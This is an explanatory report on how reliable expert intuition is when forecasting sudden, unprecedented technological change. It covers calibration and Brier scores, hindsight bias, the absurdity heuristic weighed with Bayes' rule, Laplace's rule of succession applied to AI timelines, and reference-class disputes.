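# Expert intuition about sudden technological change, and hindsight in judging predictions of it

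## What is being asked, and how a forecast is judged

People who forecast technology often have to judge changes that would be sudden and unprecedented. There are few or no records of similar cases, so experts rely on intuition, a sense that the predicted future is absurd or that it is plainly coming. Psychologists, historians and forecasting researchers have studied how reliable that sense is and how knowing the outcome distorts later opinions about who predicted well.

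Expert intuition has both underestimated and overestimated technological change. In *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901), the American astronomer Simon Newcomb argued that a flying machine able to carry even one man at will would require "some new metal or some new force". The Wright brothers flew in December 1903. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that within five years, or ten at most, AI would do radiologists' work better than they did. He called this "completely obvious" and said people should stop training new radiologists. Ten years later, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* that the number of radiologists in the United States had grown by about 10%.

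These stories raise two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is how much weight a listener at the time, who could not know what would happen, should have given Newcomb's or Hinton's conviction. The second is how someone who does know what happened can tell bad reasoning from bad luck. When the aviator Harry Atwood flew from St. Louis to New York, Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* began with Newcomb's verdict that the heavier-than-air machine was a mechanical absurdity. Whether that verdict was foolish in 1901 depends on the evidence Newcomb had then, even though the later flight makes it look foolish.

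### Capability, use and social effect

A forecast can be right about one kind of change and wrong about another, so it helps to identify which kind it concerned before scoring it. A technology can suddenly become more capable at its best, or suddenly be used by more people or for new purposes. It can also change society, for instance by altering employment, death rates or the distribution of wealth.

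Hinton's remarks mixed a claim about capability with advice about a labour market. In 2025 he said he had been speaking only about image analysis. The number of radiologists is strong evidence against the advice, but very little evidence of how well software reads a scan, because many other factors affect that number. Radiologists also consult with other doctors, monitor patients and sometimes perform procedures. Medicare and Medicaid, the US public insurance programmes, pay for a radiology study only if a licensed physician makes the final reading. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that demand for health care was rising anyway as the population aged and insurance coverage widened.

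Newcomb kept the questions apart more carefully. He doubted that anyone could build a useful flying machine, then asked what it would be good for if someone did. He thought flying from Boston to New York would hardly be faster or cheaper than taking the train, and that any engine failure would bring the machine down. He was wrong about both whether it could be built and how useful it would be, but these are different mistakes, since an enthusiast in 1901 could have been right that people would fly and still quite wrong about airlines.

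The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, divides the path from invention to widespread effect into stages: methods and capabilities, products, early adoption, and adaptation. In one of his examples, large language models are the capability, an AI code editor is the product, individuals making simple apps with it are the early adopters, and extreme personalisation of software would be the adaptation. Each stage can add delay, so a sudden advance in methods or capabilities may affect society gradually.

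### Discontinuities and unprecedented transitions

"Sudden" also needs a measure. In this report a discontinuity is a sudden jump in a measured trend, sized by how many years of earlier progress it equals. The definition follows AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a collection of historical cases by a group that studies the future of AI. Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year. A new development now takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, and it arrived in five, so the discontinuity is 95 years:

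(800 − 600) / 2 − 5 = 95

AI Impacts calls a jump moderate if it is 10 to 100 years and large if it is at least 100 years. It calls a discontinuity robust when the earlier trend was clear enough to show that the new point departs from it.

The size of a jump depends on the metric and on the curve fitted to past progress. By the group's estimate, nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per weight of explosive, but they do not clearly represent progress in energy per dollar. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of the trend in ship size if one fits an exponential curve, but only 11 or 13 years ahead if one fits a hyperbola, which steepens faster.

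An unprecedented transition is a change with no close earlier example from which a frequency could be taken. Many discontinuities do have precedents. The record for the longest bridge span has jumped by more than ten years' progress eight times, so a forecaster can use the frequency of those jumps to estimate the chance of a ninth. An unprecedented transition can also be slow. The movement of most people out of farming took generations, and the first countries to go through it had no earlier case to consult. Changes that would be both abrupt and unprecedented are the hardest to forecast, and the forecaster has to estimate a frequency from loosely similar cases or rely on a sense of what is plausible.

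### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecast can be scored if it gives a probability for a defined event and a date, but not if it only calls the event "hardly conceivable" or "completely obvious". The usual standard for a set of such probabilities is calibration, which is how closely they match the frequency of the events. Events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time.

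Calibration alone is a low bar. In a place where it rains on 30% of days, someone who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated and no help in deciding when to carry an umbrella. A good forecaster also discriminates, giving higher probabilities to the days on which rain does fall. The Brier score rewards both qualities. It takes its name from a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. In its modern form, which the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* explains, each event counts as 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not, and the score is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

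Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (stated probability − outcome)²

A score of 0 is perfect, and a score of 1 means the forecaster was completely certain of the wrong answer every time. Brier originally added the errors for "rain" and "no rain" separately, which doubles every score, so his scale runs from 0 to 2.

His own example used ten rain forecasts, with rain on three of the ten occasions. Someone who said 30% every time would miss by 0.7 on each wet occasion, which squares to 0.49, and by 0.3 on each dry one, which squares to 0.09. The three larger squared errors and seven smaller ones add up to 2.10, and dividing by ten gives a score of 0.21. The table compares this with the scores for the actual forecasts and two other fixed answers.

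| Forecast of rain, ten occasions, three wet | Modern score (0 to 1) | Original scale (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| The actual forecasts, varying by occasion | 0.095 | 0.19 |
| 30% every time | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 20% every time | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| 0% every time | 0.30 | 0.60 |

Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to be honest. Someone who believes the chance of rain is 30% expects a score of 0.21 for forecasting 30% and a worse score of 0.25 for forecasting 10%.

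When events are rare, the score barely separates a forecaster who judges their probability correctly from one who calls them impossible. Suppose that 3 in 100 predicted upheavals occur. A forecaster who says 3% each time scores 0.0291, and one who says 0% each time scores 0.0300. A similar problem arose in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which collected forecasts from 169 experts and superforecasters (people chosen for top accuracy in earlier tournaments) in 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, individual participants failed to beat a simple rule that predicts no change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not occur.

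### What a single surprise can prove

In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had given that outcome a 2.3% chance, and experts in the field 8.6%. This result alone does not show that both groups were badly miscalibrated.

One event cannot establish that, because an event that happens refutes a forecast outright only if the forecast gave it a 0% chance. A calibrated forecaster will sometimes be surprised, since about one in 43 of the events they give a 2.3% chance should happen. Someone who correctly gives forty independent events a 2.3% chance each still has a 61% chance of seeing at least one of them happen, and observers then remember that one.

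A surprising result is still evidence about which forecaster to believe. If a rival forecaster had given the Olympiad result a 25% chance, about eleven times the superforecasters' figure, we should trust the rival somewhat more after the result. How much more depends on how credible the rival was beforehand.

Measuring calibration takes many forecasts, because short runs are noisy. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives each of ten events a 30% chance, between one and five of them will happen more than 90% of the time. Estimating one person's miscalibration often takes 100 trials or more, according to *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), an experimental study of how people learn to give better probabilities. Mandel and Barnes (2014) had over 1,500 forecasts from about six years of work when they judged the record of one strategic assessment unit in *Accuracy of forecasts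 in strategic intelligence*.

Large errors show up sooner. If someone gives 3% to each of twenty independent changes and five of them occur, a calibrated forecaster would have had about a 1 in 4,000 chance of doing that badly. That figure depends heavily on the changes being independent. Forecasts about several AI benchmarks can all fail together because AI in general moved faster than expected, and four such misses are then closer to one miss as evidence of poor calibration.

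### The direction of an error and its confidence

In *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy distinguish three kinds of overconfidence: overestimating one's own performance, wrongly ranking oneself above other people, and being too certain that one's beliefs are accurate. This report uses the word in a sense closest to the third. Overconfident forecasters state probabilities too close to 0% or 100% for their accuracy, and underconfident forecasters state probabilities too far from those extremes.

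Errors also differ in direction. A forecaster who gives a 3% chance to changes that occur 25% of the time underpredicts change. The same forecaster is overconfident in the status quo, giving it a 97% chance when it lasts only 75% of the time. A forecaster who gives a 25% chance to changes that occur 3% of the time overpredicts change and is underconfident in the status quo.

Brier published a tally of 85 rain forecasts. In two of its ranges the forecasts overstated the chance of rain, but they were overconfident in one and underconfident in the other. When the stated chance was between 80 and 100%, rain followed half the time, so the forecasts were too confident of rain. When it was between 20 and 39%, rain followed 10% of the time, so they were not confident enough of dry weather.

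Researchers can separate the two errors with a simple equation. The log-odds of a probability p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which is zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below. The model in *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* draws a straight line between the log-odds people state and the log-odds of what happens:

actual log-odds = α × stated log-odds + β

Perfect calibration means α = 1 and β = 0. An α below 1 indicates overconfidence, which the study calls over-extremity, and a β above 0 indicates underprediction. The 300 participants were novices judging whether images of white blood cells showed blasts, immature cells that can be a sign of cancer. Before they saw any help from an AI, their miscalibration was almost entirely overconfidence, with an average α of about 0.28 and an average β of about 0.1. At those values, an answer of "90%" corresponds to a true frequency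 of roughly two in three, and "10%" to a little over one in three.

Under this equation, two different faults could produce the 3% forecaster's record. One is general overconfidence, with an α of about 0.32 and no directional bias. The other is a strong bias against change without general overconfidence, with an α of 1 and a β of about 2.4. The forecaster's other predictions would distinguish the two. If the forecaster is overconfident, changes given a 97% chance will happen only 75% of the time. If the forecaster is biased against change, changes given a 50% chance will happen about nine times in ten. A collection of famous dismissals, however long, cannot show which fault the experts had, because it leaves out everything they thought likely.

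Forecasts of a quantity are also hard to judge from the median alone. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that the actual cost was $7.50. Both groups overpredicted change, but readers cannot tell whether they were overconfident without knowing how wide a range of prices they considered possible.

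### Hindsight bias and outcome bias

Even with good records, hindsight bias can distort how people look back at a forecast. Once they know an outcome, people tend to judge it to have been more likely or foreseeable than it was judged beforehand. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured this effect in experiments in the 1970s. The review article *Hindsight Bias* divides it into distorted memory, altered beliefs about how likely the event was, and inflated beliefs about one's own ability to predict.

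Outcome bias, which Baron and Hershey (1988) examine in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, is the tendency to judge the quality of a decision or forecast by its outcome rather than by what was known when it was made. For example, a reader might accept that the evidence in 1901 was poor but still mark Newcomb down because aeroplanes later flew. Believing that anyone in 1901 could have predicted the aeroplane is hindsight bias.

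When there is only one event to score, a Brier score can't distinguish good reasoning from luck. If the event happens, a forecaster who gave it a 90% chance scores 0.01 and one who gave it a 10% chance scores 0.81 (lower is better), whatever their reasons.

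## Whether a feeling of absurdity counts as evidence

One outcome cannot show whether a forecaster reasoned well, so we have to examine the reasons. People often reject a forecast of radical change because it sounds absurd. This is an example of the absurdity heuristic, the habit of treating a claim as improbable because it is very unlike anything familiar. How far to trust the heuristic depends on how often absurd-sounding claims come true and on what else the listener knows.

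### How the heuristic works and where it fails

The AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias*, compared this habit with the representativeness heuristic, psychologists' name for judging how probable something is by how closely it resembles a typical case. The absurdity heuristic is the reverse, in which people think an event is less probable the less it resembles what usually happens. Someone who hears that an egg unscrambled itself or that water flowed uphill can reasonably doubt it without doing any physics. LessWrong Wiki's *Absurdity heuristic*, a glossary entry from the online forum that hosted much of this debate, describes the habit as normally very useful for detecting nonsense.

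Yudkowsky credited the economist Robin Hanson with the point that a heuristic, or shortcut, is not necessarily a bias. It produces a bias only where it goes wrong systematically. In *What Evidence Ease of Imagination?*, Hanson had asked whether people overestimate or underestimate the probability of scenarios that are easy to imagine. He left the question open, because the fact that people use a shortcut doesn't settle it. Nearly all unsupported objects fall, but helium balloons don't, and the practical problem is knowing when to expect such exceptions.

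Yudkowsky expected a feeling of absurdity to mislead people in three situations. First, someone may know the underlying laws, in which case a calculation of how fast a balloon will rise should override the sense that things fall. Second, people may have good indirect evidence but disregard it because the conclusion sounds wrong. His example is research finding no net benefit from extra medical spending, which people may reject only because they think of medicine as something that cures. Third, the familiar pattern may not last for the whole period of the forecast, which Yudkowsky thought was usually the case for forecasts fifty years ahead.

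He did not conclude that anything can happen. As far as he knew, no twentieth-century event that would have seemed absurd in the nineteenth century broke the law of conservation of energy, which physicists already knew in 1850. A commenter objected that nuclear reactions do break the 1850 version, which did not count mass as a form of energy. Even so, the law was a much better guide to the next century than everyday familiarity.

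Yudkowsky's strongest claim was that, over the last few centuries, the absurdity heuristic had done worse than maximum entropy, which means spreading probability evenly over the possibilities. He wrote that people had used it to rule out what then happened, and would have done better to say "I don't know".

### The forecasts that the examples leave out

Yudkowsky's companion post, *Stranger Than History*, asks the reader to imagine choosing in 1901 between two lists of claims that would both have sounded crazy. One list is invented and includes a colour that affects gravity and a future in which people prefer spanking criminals to jailing them. The other turned out to be true and includes an exact speed limit for all moving objects and a worldwide computer network.

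A commenter replied that the exercise relies on hindsight, since "most things that would have sounded silly in 1901 really were silly". Someone who picked out predictions from 1901 that were as strange as the true list would probably not have picked an accurate one. Another commenter, under the post on the absurdity heuristic, called the surprising truths a highly self-selected sample. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises because the cases we see were picked, or remembered, for how they turned out.

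A two-by-two table makes the objection precise. Suppose someone in 1900 had recorded 10,000 forecasts of radical change, along with listeners' reactions, and we could now check every forecast. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| | Came true | Did not come true | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seemed absurd | 140 | 9,310 | 9,450 |
| Did not seem absurd | 60 | 490 | 550 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

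The well-known stories of mistaken dismissals all come from the 140 forecasts in the table that seemed absurd and came true. They prove that an absurd-sounding forecast can come true, but not how often that happens. To calculate the rate, we also need the 9,310 forecasts that seemed absurd and failed, which few people preserve. A historian could fill a book with the 140 successes, even though they make up only 1.5% of the absurd-sounding forecasts in this table.

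Stories of technological surprises also leave out the forecasts that came true without ever seeming absurd, because those make dull anecdotes. One of Yudkowsky's commenters remembered reading a list of predictions from 1900 of which perhaps half were right or nearly right, though a half-remembered list is weak evidence.

It is also hard to decide which row a forecast belongs in. A modern reader who guesses how something would have sounded in 1901 already knows what happened, so the reactions need to come from documents of the time. How absurd a forecast sounds also depends on who hears it. A commenter on *Stranger Than History* pointed out that the physicists George FitzGerald, in 1889, and Hendrik Lorentz, in 1892, had independently proposed that moving objects contract. Leading physicists in 1901 might therefore have found parts of relativity much less strange than the public did. Yudkowsky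 agreed that specialists often foresee the events that seem most absurd, and took this as support for his view that judging a future event requires deep technical study and that "surface absurdity counts for nothing".

The absence of change can also sound absurd. Another commenter listed facts about the present that people in the past would have found incredible, including that nobody had been to the Moon since 1972 and that the world still burned fossil fuels on a large scale. Someone in 1969 could have rejected a forecast of stagnation because it sounded absurd.

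### Whether "I don't know" would have done better

Whether the heuristic did worse than ignorance depends on what the ignorant forecaster says. Suppose that "I don't know" means giving every claim a 50% chance, and that one absurd-sounding claim in ten comes true, a generous rate. One common scoring method, harsher than the Brier score on confident mistakes, multiplies together the probabilities that a forecaster gave to what actually happened. Higher scores are better. Over ten claims, of which one comes true, the results are:

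| Probability given to each claim | Score over ten claims |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 1% | 0.009 |
| 10% | 0.039 |
| 50% | 0.001 |

If one in ten absurd-sounding claims comes true, the forecaster who gives each a 10% chance scores best. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post used similar figures to show the danger of calling things absurd. Compared with saying 10%, saying 1% lowers the score by a factor of ten on the claim that comes true and raises it by little more than a factor of two on the other nine combined. But the forecaster who says 1% scores about nine times higher than the one who says 50%. The forecaster who says 50% scores higher only if more than about 15% of the claims come true.

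Someone who assigns 0% to every strange claim scores zero as soon as one comes true. Yudkowsky's criticism is therefore sound against people who rule out strange futures completely, but it probably fails against people who give each one a low probability. If "I don't know" means dividing the probability among hundreds of competing futures, each gets a small share, and the advice amounts to never saying zero.

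The future can be absurd even if most absurd predictions are false. With enough independent unlikely predictions, at least one is likely to come true, so a listener who rightly doubts each one can still be wrong to expect all of them to fail.

### Weighing the reaction with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the exact weight of a reaction as evidence. It works with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

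odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often the evidence appears when a claim is true than when it is false. Here the evidence is a listener's reaction that a forecast is absurd. If listeners react this way to true forecasts as often as to false ones, the ratio is 1 and the reaction is not evidence either way. Yudkowsky claims this when he says that surface absurdity counts for nothing.

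The illustrative figures in the earlier table lead to a different answer. In that table, 2% of the forecasts are true, so the starting odds that a forecast is true are 2 to 98, or about 0.0204. Listeners find 95% of the false forecasts absurd (9,310 of 9,800) and 70% of the true ones (140 of 200), which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.70/0.95, or about 0.74. Multiplying the starting odds by this ratio gives odds of about 0.015, so the probability that the forecast is true falls from 2% to about 1.5%. The feeling of absurdity is therefore weak evidence against a forecast, and nearly all of the listener's doubt should come from the low starting probability.

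The next table shows how the result changes with the starting probability and the share of true forecasts that seem absurd. In every row, 95% of false forecasts seem absurd.

| True forecasts that seem absurd | Likelihood ratio | Probability if it started at 2% | Probability if it started at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.00 | 2.0% | 30% |
| 70% | 0.74 | 1.5% | 24% |
| 20% | 0.21 | 0.43% | 8.3% |
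| 1% | 0.01 | 0.02% | 0.45% |

A feeling that a forecast is absurd is strong evidence against it only if true forecasts rarely provoke that feeling. This might hold for a physicist's reaction to a perpetual motion machine, because the reaction draws on a law that has survived many tests. It probably doesn't hold for a layperson's reaction to a new technology, because nearly every radical forecast sounds odd to an outsider, including those that come true.

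Part of Yudkowsky's argument holds despite the selection objection. The likelihood ratio is the share of true forecasts that seem absurd divided by the share of false forecasts that do. The second share cannot exceed 100%, so the ratio cannot be lower than the first. If 70% of the great changes in history sounded absurd beforehand, then a forecast's apparent absurdity can cut the odds that it is true by at most 30%, however many absurd-sounding predictions failed. Estimating the share of true forecasts that seem absurd requires only a list of the changes that happened, but the list must be complete and include those that surprised nobody. A list of only the surprising changes would overstate the share.

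When a listener who finds almost every radical forecast absurd takes one seriously, we may learn more than we do from another dismissal. In the illustrative table, 30% of the true forecasts and 5% of the false ones are not called absurd. The likelihood ratio is therefore 6, so a forecast with a 2% probability of being true rises to about 11% when the listener doesn't call it absurd.

Listeners can also count the same doubt twice. If someone starts at 2% because the forecast is unlike anything that has happened before, that figure already accounts for its strangeness, and it is a mistake to lower it again because the forecast sounds strange. Similarly, ten expert colleagues who trained together and are reacting to the same odd feature of a proposal provide little more evidence than one of them. If their reactions were independent, each with a likelihood ratio of 0.74, the combined ratio would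 be about 0.05, which would reduce a 2% chance to 0.1%.

One of Yudkowsky's commenters suspected that the argument mixed up two meanings of "absurd", which can describe a claim that seems implausible on the surface or one whose probability is below some tiny figure such as 1 in 1,000. The commenter thought that surface implausibility was some evidence against a claim, but that it could never by itself justify the tiny figure for a forecast about the distant future. The arithmetic supports this, because getting from 2% to 1 in 1,000 would require a feeling of absurdity to be about twenty times as common for false forecasts as for true ones.

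### The opposite feeling, that change is near

Some people have the reverse intuition, that a radical change must be coming because it is so easy to picture. Hanson's post on ease of imagination quotes the writer Will Wilkinson, who mocked a political forecast that rested on what was "easy to imagine". Wilkinson pointed out that it is also easy to imagine that the Kaiser won the First World War. A commenter added that many of the scenes people imagine come from fiction and television news, where material is chosen for reasons other than its probability.

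The same calculation applies to a feeling that change is imminent. Suppose, again for illustration, that the feeling accompanies 60% of the changes that arrive within ten years and 30% of those that don't. The likelihood ratio is 2, and a 2% chance rises to about 4%. If the feeling accompanies only 3% of the changes that don't arrive, the ratio is 20 and the chance rises to 29%. To raise a 2% chance to 90%, the feeling would have to be 441 times as common for changes that arrive as for those that don't. Someone who started at 50% would need a ratio of only 9.

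Here the missing evidence is how often people feel that change is near before changes that fail to arrive. The rarer these false alarms are, the stronger the feeling is as evidence. If enthusiasts have the feeling before 30% of the changes that fail to arrive, the ratio is at most 3.3, even if they also have it before every real change. The feeling could then raise the 2% chance to no more than about 6%. To measure the share of false alarms, a researcher has to find the failed expectations, which people forget more readily than the inventions that succeeded.

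Forecasts that include a date produce more false alarms, because a ten-year forecast fails if the change takes thirty years. Someone might be good at sensing which technologies will eventually work but poor at sensing when, and a listener can't tell from "it is plainly coming" which of these skills the speaker is relying on.

### The outside view and Laplace's rule

All these calculations need a starting probability from another source. One way to get it is to ignore the details of a case and use statistics on how similar cases turned out, which forecasters call the outside view. Hanson (2008), in *Outside View of Singularity*, took the term from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, who contrast it with an inside view that examines the plan at hand, its obstacles and the ways it might unfold. The set of similar cases is the reference class, and the frequency of the event within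 it is the base rate.

*“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (Yudkowsky, 2010) recounts some of the experimental evidence for using the outside view for everyday tasks. Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it, which was also when they told researchers they had usually finished similar work. In another experiment, people who described exactly when, where and how they would do their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week early, while those who gave only a date expected to finish four days early. Both groups finished about three days before Christmas, so the detailed planning had only made the forecasts worse.

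An unprecedented event has a base rate of zero, which taken literally would mean it could never happen. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a way around this in 1774. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) traces the history of his method. Laplace assumed that the event has a fixed but unknown chance p of happening in each period, and that before any observations, every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely.

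The result takes three steps. For a given p, the chance that the event fails to occur in n periods running is (1 − p)ⁿ. Averaging this over all values of p from 0 to 1 gives 1/(n + 1). By the same reasoning, the chance that it fails to occur in n + m periods running is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second result by the first gives the chance of m more quiet periods after n quiet ones:

chance of no event in the next m periods = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

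The chance that the event happens at least once is whatever remains:

chance of the event in the next m periods = m/(n + m + 1)

By Laplace's rule of succession, if something has not happened in 100 years, its chance of happening in the next 25 is 25/126, or about 20%. If it has not happened in 10,000 years, the chance is 25/10,026, or about 0.25%. Two forecasters who accept the same historical facts and apply the same rule can therefore differ by a factor of about eighty, because one starts counting from the first serious attempts at the thing and the other from the first farmers.

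Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, shows the same problem with real dates. He estimated the chance that researchers would develop artificial general intelligence, software able to do almost any mental task as well as a person, by 2036. Counting from 1956, when the field of AI began, he had 64 years of failure up to 2020 and estimated a 20% chance of success in the next 16 years. Counting from 1800 lowered the estimate to 7%, and counting from 2000 raised it to 43%.

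### How much the assumptions matter

Laplace's rule also depends on the length of a period. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, imagine a region that has gone ten years without an earthquake. If the decade counts as one period, the chance of an earthquake in the next decade is 1/3. If it counts as ten periods of a year each, the chance is 10/21, or 48%. They recommend a formula for an unseen event that avoids the problem, in which T is the time observed so far and t is the time ahead:

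chance of the event = t/(T + t)

For 100 quiet years and 25 years ahead, this gives 20%, almost the same as before.

A more serious fault is that Laplace's rule is far too optimistic about new projects. It gives each one a 50% chance of success in its first year and a 91% chance within ten years. *Rethinking Laplace’s Rule of Succession* attributes this to the assumption that all values of p, the yearly chance of success, are equally likely. The rule therefore starts by treating a value between 0 and 0.0001 as just as likely as one between 0.3456 and 0.3457, although many processes succeed only in rare circumstances.

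Davidson's remedy is to choose a lower chance for the first year, based on what we know about ambitious research in general. If that chance is 1 in N, and each failure then lowers it in the way that Davidson prefers, the formula becomes:

chance of the event in the next m periods = m/(N + n + m − 1)

Setting N to 2 gives Laplace's rule. Davidson's central choice was 300, which cut his estimate for 2036 from 20% to 4% when he measured effort in calendar years.

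Laplace's rule leaves out the possibility that the event can never happen. In 1932 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane suggested giving that possibility its own starting probability. Suppose we start with a 50% chance of "never" and use Laplace's assumptions for the rest. Each year without the event then makes "never" more likely, and after 100 such years its probability is 101/102. The chance of the event in the next 25 years is then about 0.2%, compared with 20% under Laplace's rule.

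That collapse comes largely from the high chance Laplace's rule gives to early success. A century of failure is strong evidence of impossibility if we expected success in the first few years, but weak evidence if we expected a long wait. This table shows the chance of the event within the next 25 years, and its last row combines Haldane's idea with Davidson's lower starting chance.

| Starting assumption | After 100 quiet years | After 10,000 quiet years |
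|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule | 20% | 0.25% |
| First-year chance of 1 in 300 | 5.9% | 0.24% |
| Laplace's rule, with a 50% chance of "never" | 0.2% | 0.00002% |
| First-year chance of 1 in 300, with a 50% chance of "never" | 2.5% | 0.007% |

After a hundred years without the event, estimates of its probability can range from 0.2% to 20% even when forecasters agree about what has happened. To choose among these estimates, a forecaster has to judge whether the event is possible and how hard it looked at the beginning, and both judgements are about how the technology works.

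The nineteenth-century mathematician Augustus De Morgan, whom Wagenmakers and colleagues quote, gave a similar warning. The rule assumes that we know only how past cases turned out, and we usually know more. Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* illustrates this with Laplace's own example, the chance that the Sun will rise tomorrow. Applied to five thousand years of sunrises, the rule gave odds of about 1.8 million to 1, but anyone who knows why the Sun appears to rise has a much better reason for confidence.

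For technology, knowledge of this kind can raise the estimate as well as lower it. A commenter on *Limitations of Laplace's Rule of Succession* noted that the rule treats each year as an identical attempt, whereas better tools presumably make success more likely over time. Ten thousand years without a flying machine was weak evidence about whether one would be built in the 1900s, because builders by then had light petrol engines.

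### Disputes over reference classes

When no past case closely resembles an event, people can choose which reference class to put it in, and the choice may decide the forecast. Yudkowsky called the resulting exchanges "reference class tennis". His example was a dispute about whether AI systems might one day improve themselves so fast that the world changes abruptly. A forum member called taw classed that expectation with other beliefs in a coming new world, and said such beliefs had come true 0% of the time. Hanson classed the event with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, each of which greatly increased the rate of growth. Yudkowsky answered that, if he had to pick a comparison, he would pick the origin of life.

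The first two classes measure different things. The class taw chose contains predictions, so it bears on how far to trust someone who predicts a new world. Hanson's contains transitions that took place, so it bears on how often such transitions happen, whether or not anyone predicts them. Both could be accurate, because predictions of a new world may nearly always be wrong even if a great transition happens every few thousand years.

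Even within Hanson's class, the answer depends on how one measures time. Two of his transitions, farming and industry, fall within about the last 10,000 years. With those dates, Sevilla and Erdil's rule for events that have already occurred gives about a 2% chance of another in the next century. But Hanson compared eras by how much growth they contained. The world economy now doubles about every 15 years, compared with roughly every 860 in the farming era, so a century today contains as many doublings as some 5,700 years of farming. On that scale, he wrote in *Outside View of Singularity*, we are perhaps overdue for another transition. In a 2000 paper quoted in *A Note on Historical Economic Growth*, he had concluded that it was hard to rule out a very dramatic change within the next century.

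Hanson's best argument for relying on such classes is that errors build up in long chains of reasoning about details. People like inside views partly because they can show off what they know, and they can always find a reason to call the present case an exception, as investors did during the dot-com boom. Hanson also answered those who think a sudden transformation is too absurd to consider, arguing in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* that most innovations don't change the basic growth rate but a few extremely rare ones have changed everything, so another such change could lie ahead.

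Yudkowsky accepted the outside view for homework and shopping, where there are many similar past cases, and a new one differs from them only as much as they differ from each other. He denied that a handful of events as unlike each other as the first brains and the steam engine could support a forecast in the same way. He had argued in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* in 2005 that a true outside view means looking up what happened the last dozen times someone tried almost the same thing. Picking analogies is a different activity, and he thought people often pick them to suit a conclusion they already hold. He preferred to reason about causes and accept that the predictions would be weak and vague.

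In the comments on Yudkowsky's 2010 post, Hanson replied that he had never meant a reference class to end the discussion. He regarded inside and outside views as the ends of a continuum. Both rely on abstractions such as "growth rate" or "intelligence", and he wanted each side to defend its abstractions by saying what detail they leave out and how well they have served other forecasters. Yudkowsky proposed dropping the labels and listing the past events as bare facts, to see how much they imply about the new one. He thought the inference from farming to self-improving AI would then look weak.

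Yudkowsky is right that the homework experiments don't support a method just because it is called an outside view. As *Multitudinous outside views* observes, choosing a reference class already requires an idea of which events are similar, and that idea is part of an inside view. *Taboo “Outside View”* recommends dropping the term, because people now apply it to many different methods. But Hanson's worry about long chains of reasoning applies to Yudkowsky's alternative, and a causal story about an unprecedented event has no record of past successes either.

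A forecaster can avoid some of the argument over which reference class to use by using several at once. Davidson used four to choose his first-year chance. One was ambitious technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build, for which he listed 11 examples with a median completion time of 75 years. Another was technology that transforms work and society. He called all his arguments from these classes fairly weak and thought any first-year chance from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 was reasonable. He also varied the start date and the measure of research effort, and allowed for the possibility that no one will ever succeed. His resulting estimate for 2036 was about 8%, with plausible alternatives from 1% to 18%. He deliberately left out evidence of how close AI systems had already come.

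## When expert intuition is reliable

When past cases are few and dissimilar, a forecast depends heavily on judgement, and people usually turn to experts. Psychologists disagreed for decades about whether they should. Some, including Gary Klein, watched professionals at work and admired their intuition. Others, including Daniel Kahneman, compared professionals with simple formulas and usually preferred the formulas. When Kahneman and Klein examined their disagreement in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they found that little of it remained. They concluded that an intuition deserves trust when it concerns something regular enough to learn and comes from a person who has had a real chance to learn it. *Expertise in Decision Making*, by Larrick and Feiler, describes a clear consensus since the 1990s that such expertise exists but emerges only under specifiable conditions.

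### Intuition as recognition

Kahneman and Klein adopt the psychologist Herbert Simon's definition of intuition as nothing more than recognition. An expert sees a cue in the situation and recalls information associated with it, and that information supplies the answer. Researchers have estimated that a chess master can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns at sight, and strong players need about ten years of serious play to acquire them.

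Klein and his colleagues studied the commanders of firefighting crews, expecting them to weigh two options against each other, but the commanders usually thought of only one. They imagined carrying it out, corrected any fault they noticed, and acted. Experts may also be right when they cannot give reasons. In another study, nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Careful interviews drew out the cues they were using. Some had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

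People also have intuitions about things they have never learned to recognise. Kahneman and Klein give the example of Julie, a student about to graduate who could read fluently at the age of four. Asked to guess her average grade, most people immediately think of one as impressive as her early reading, although the two are only weakly related. They have answered the easier question of how impressive her reading was. Someone who watches a striking demonstration of a new machine could make the same mistake by judging how soon the machine will change an industry from how impressive the demonstration is.

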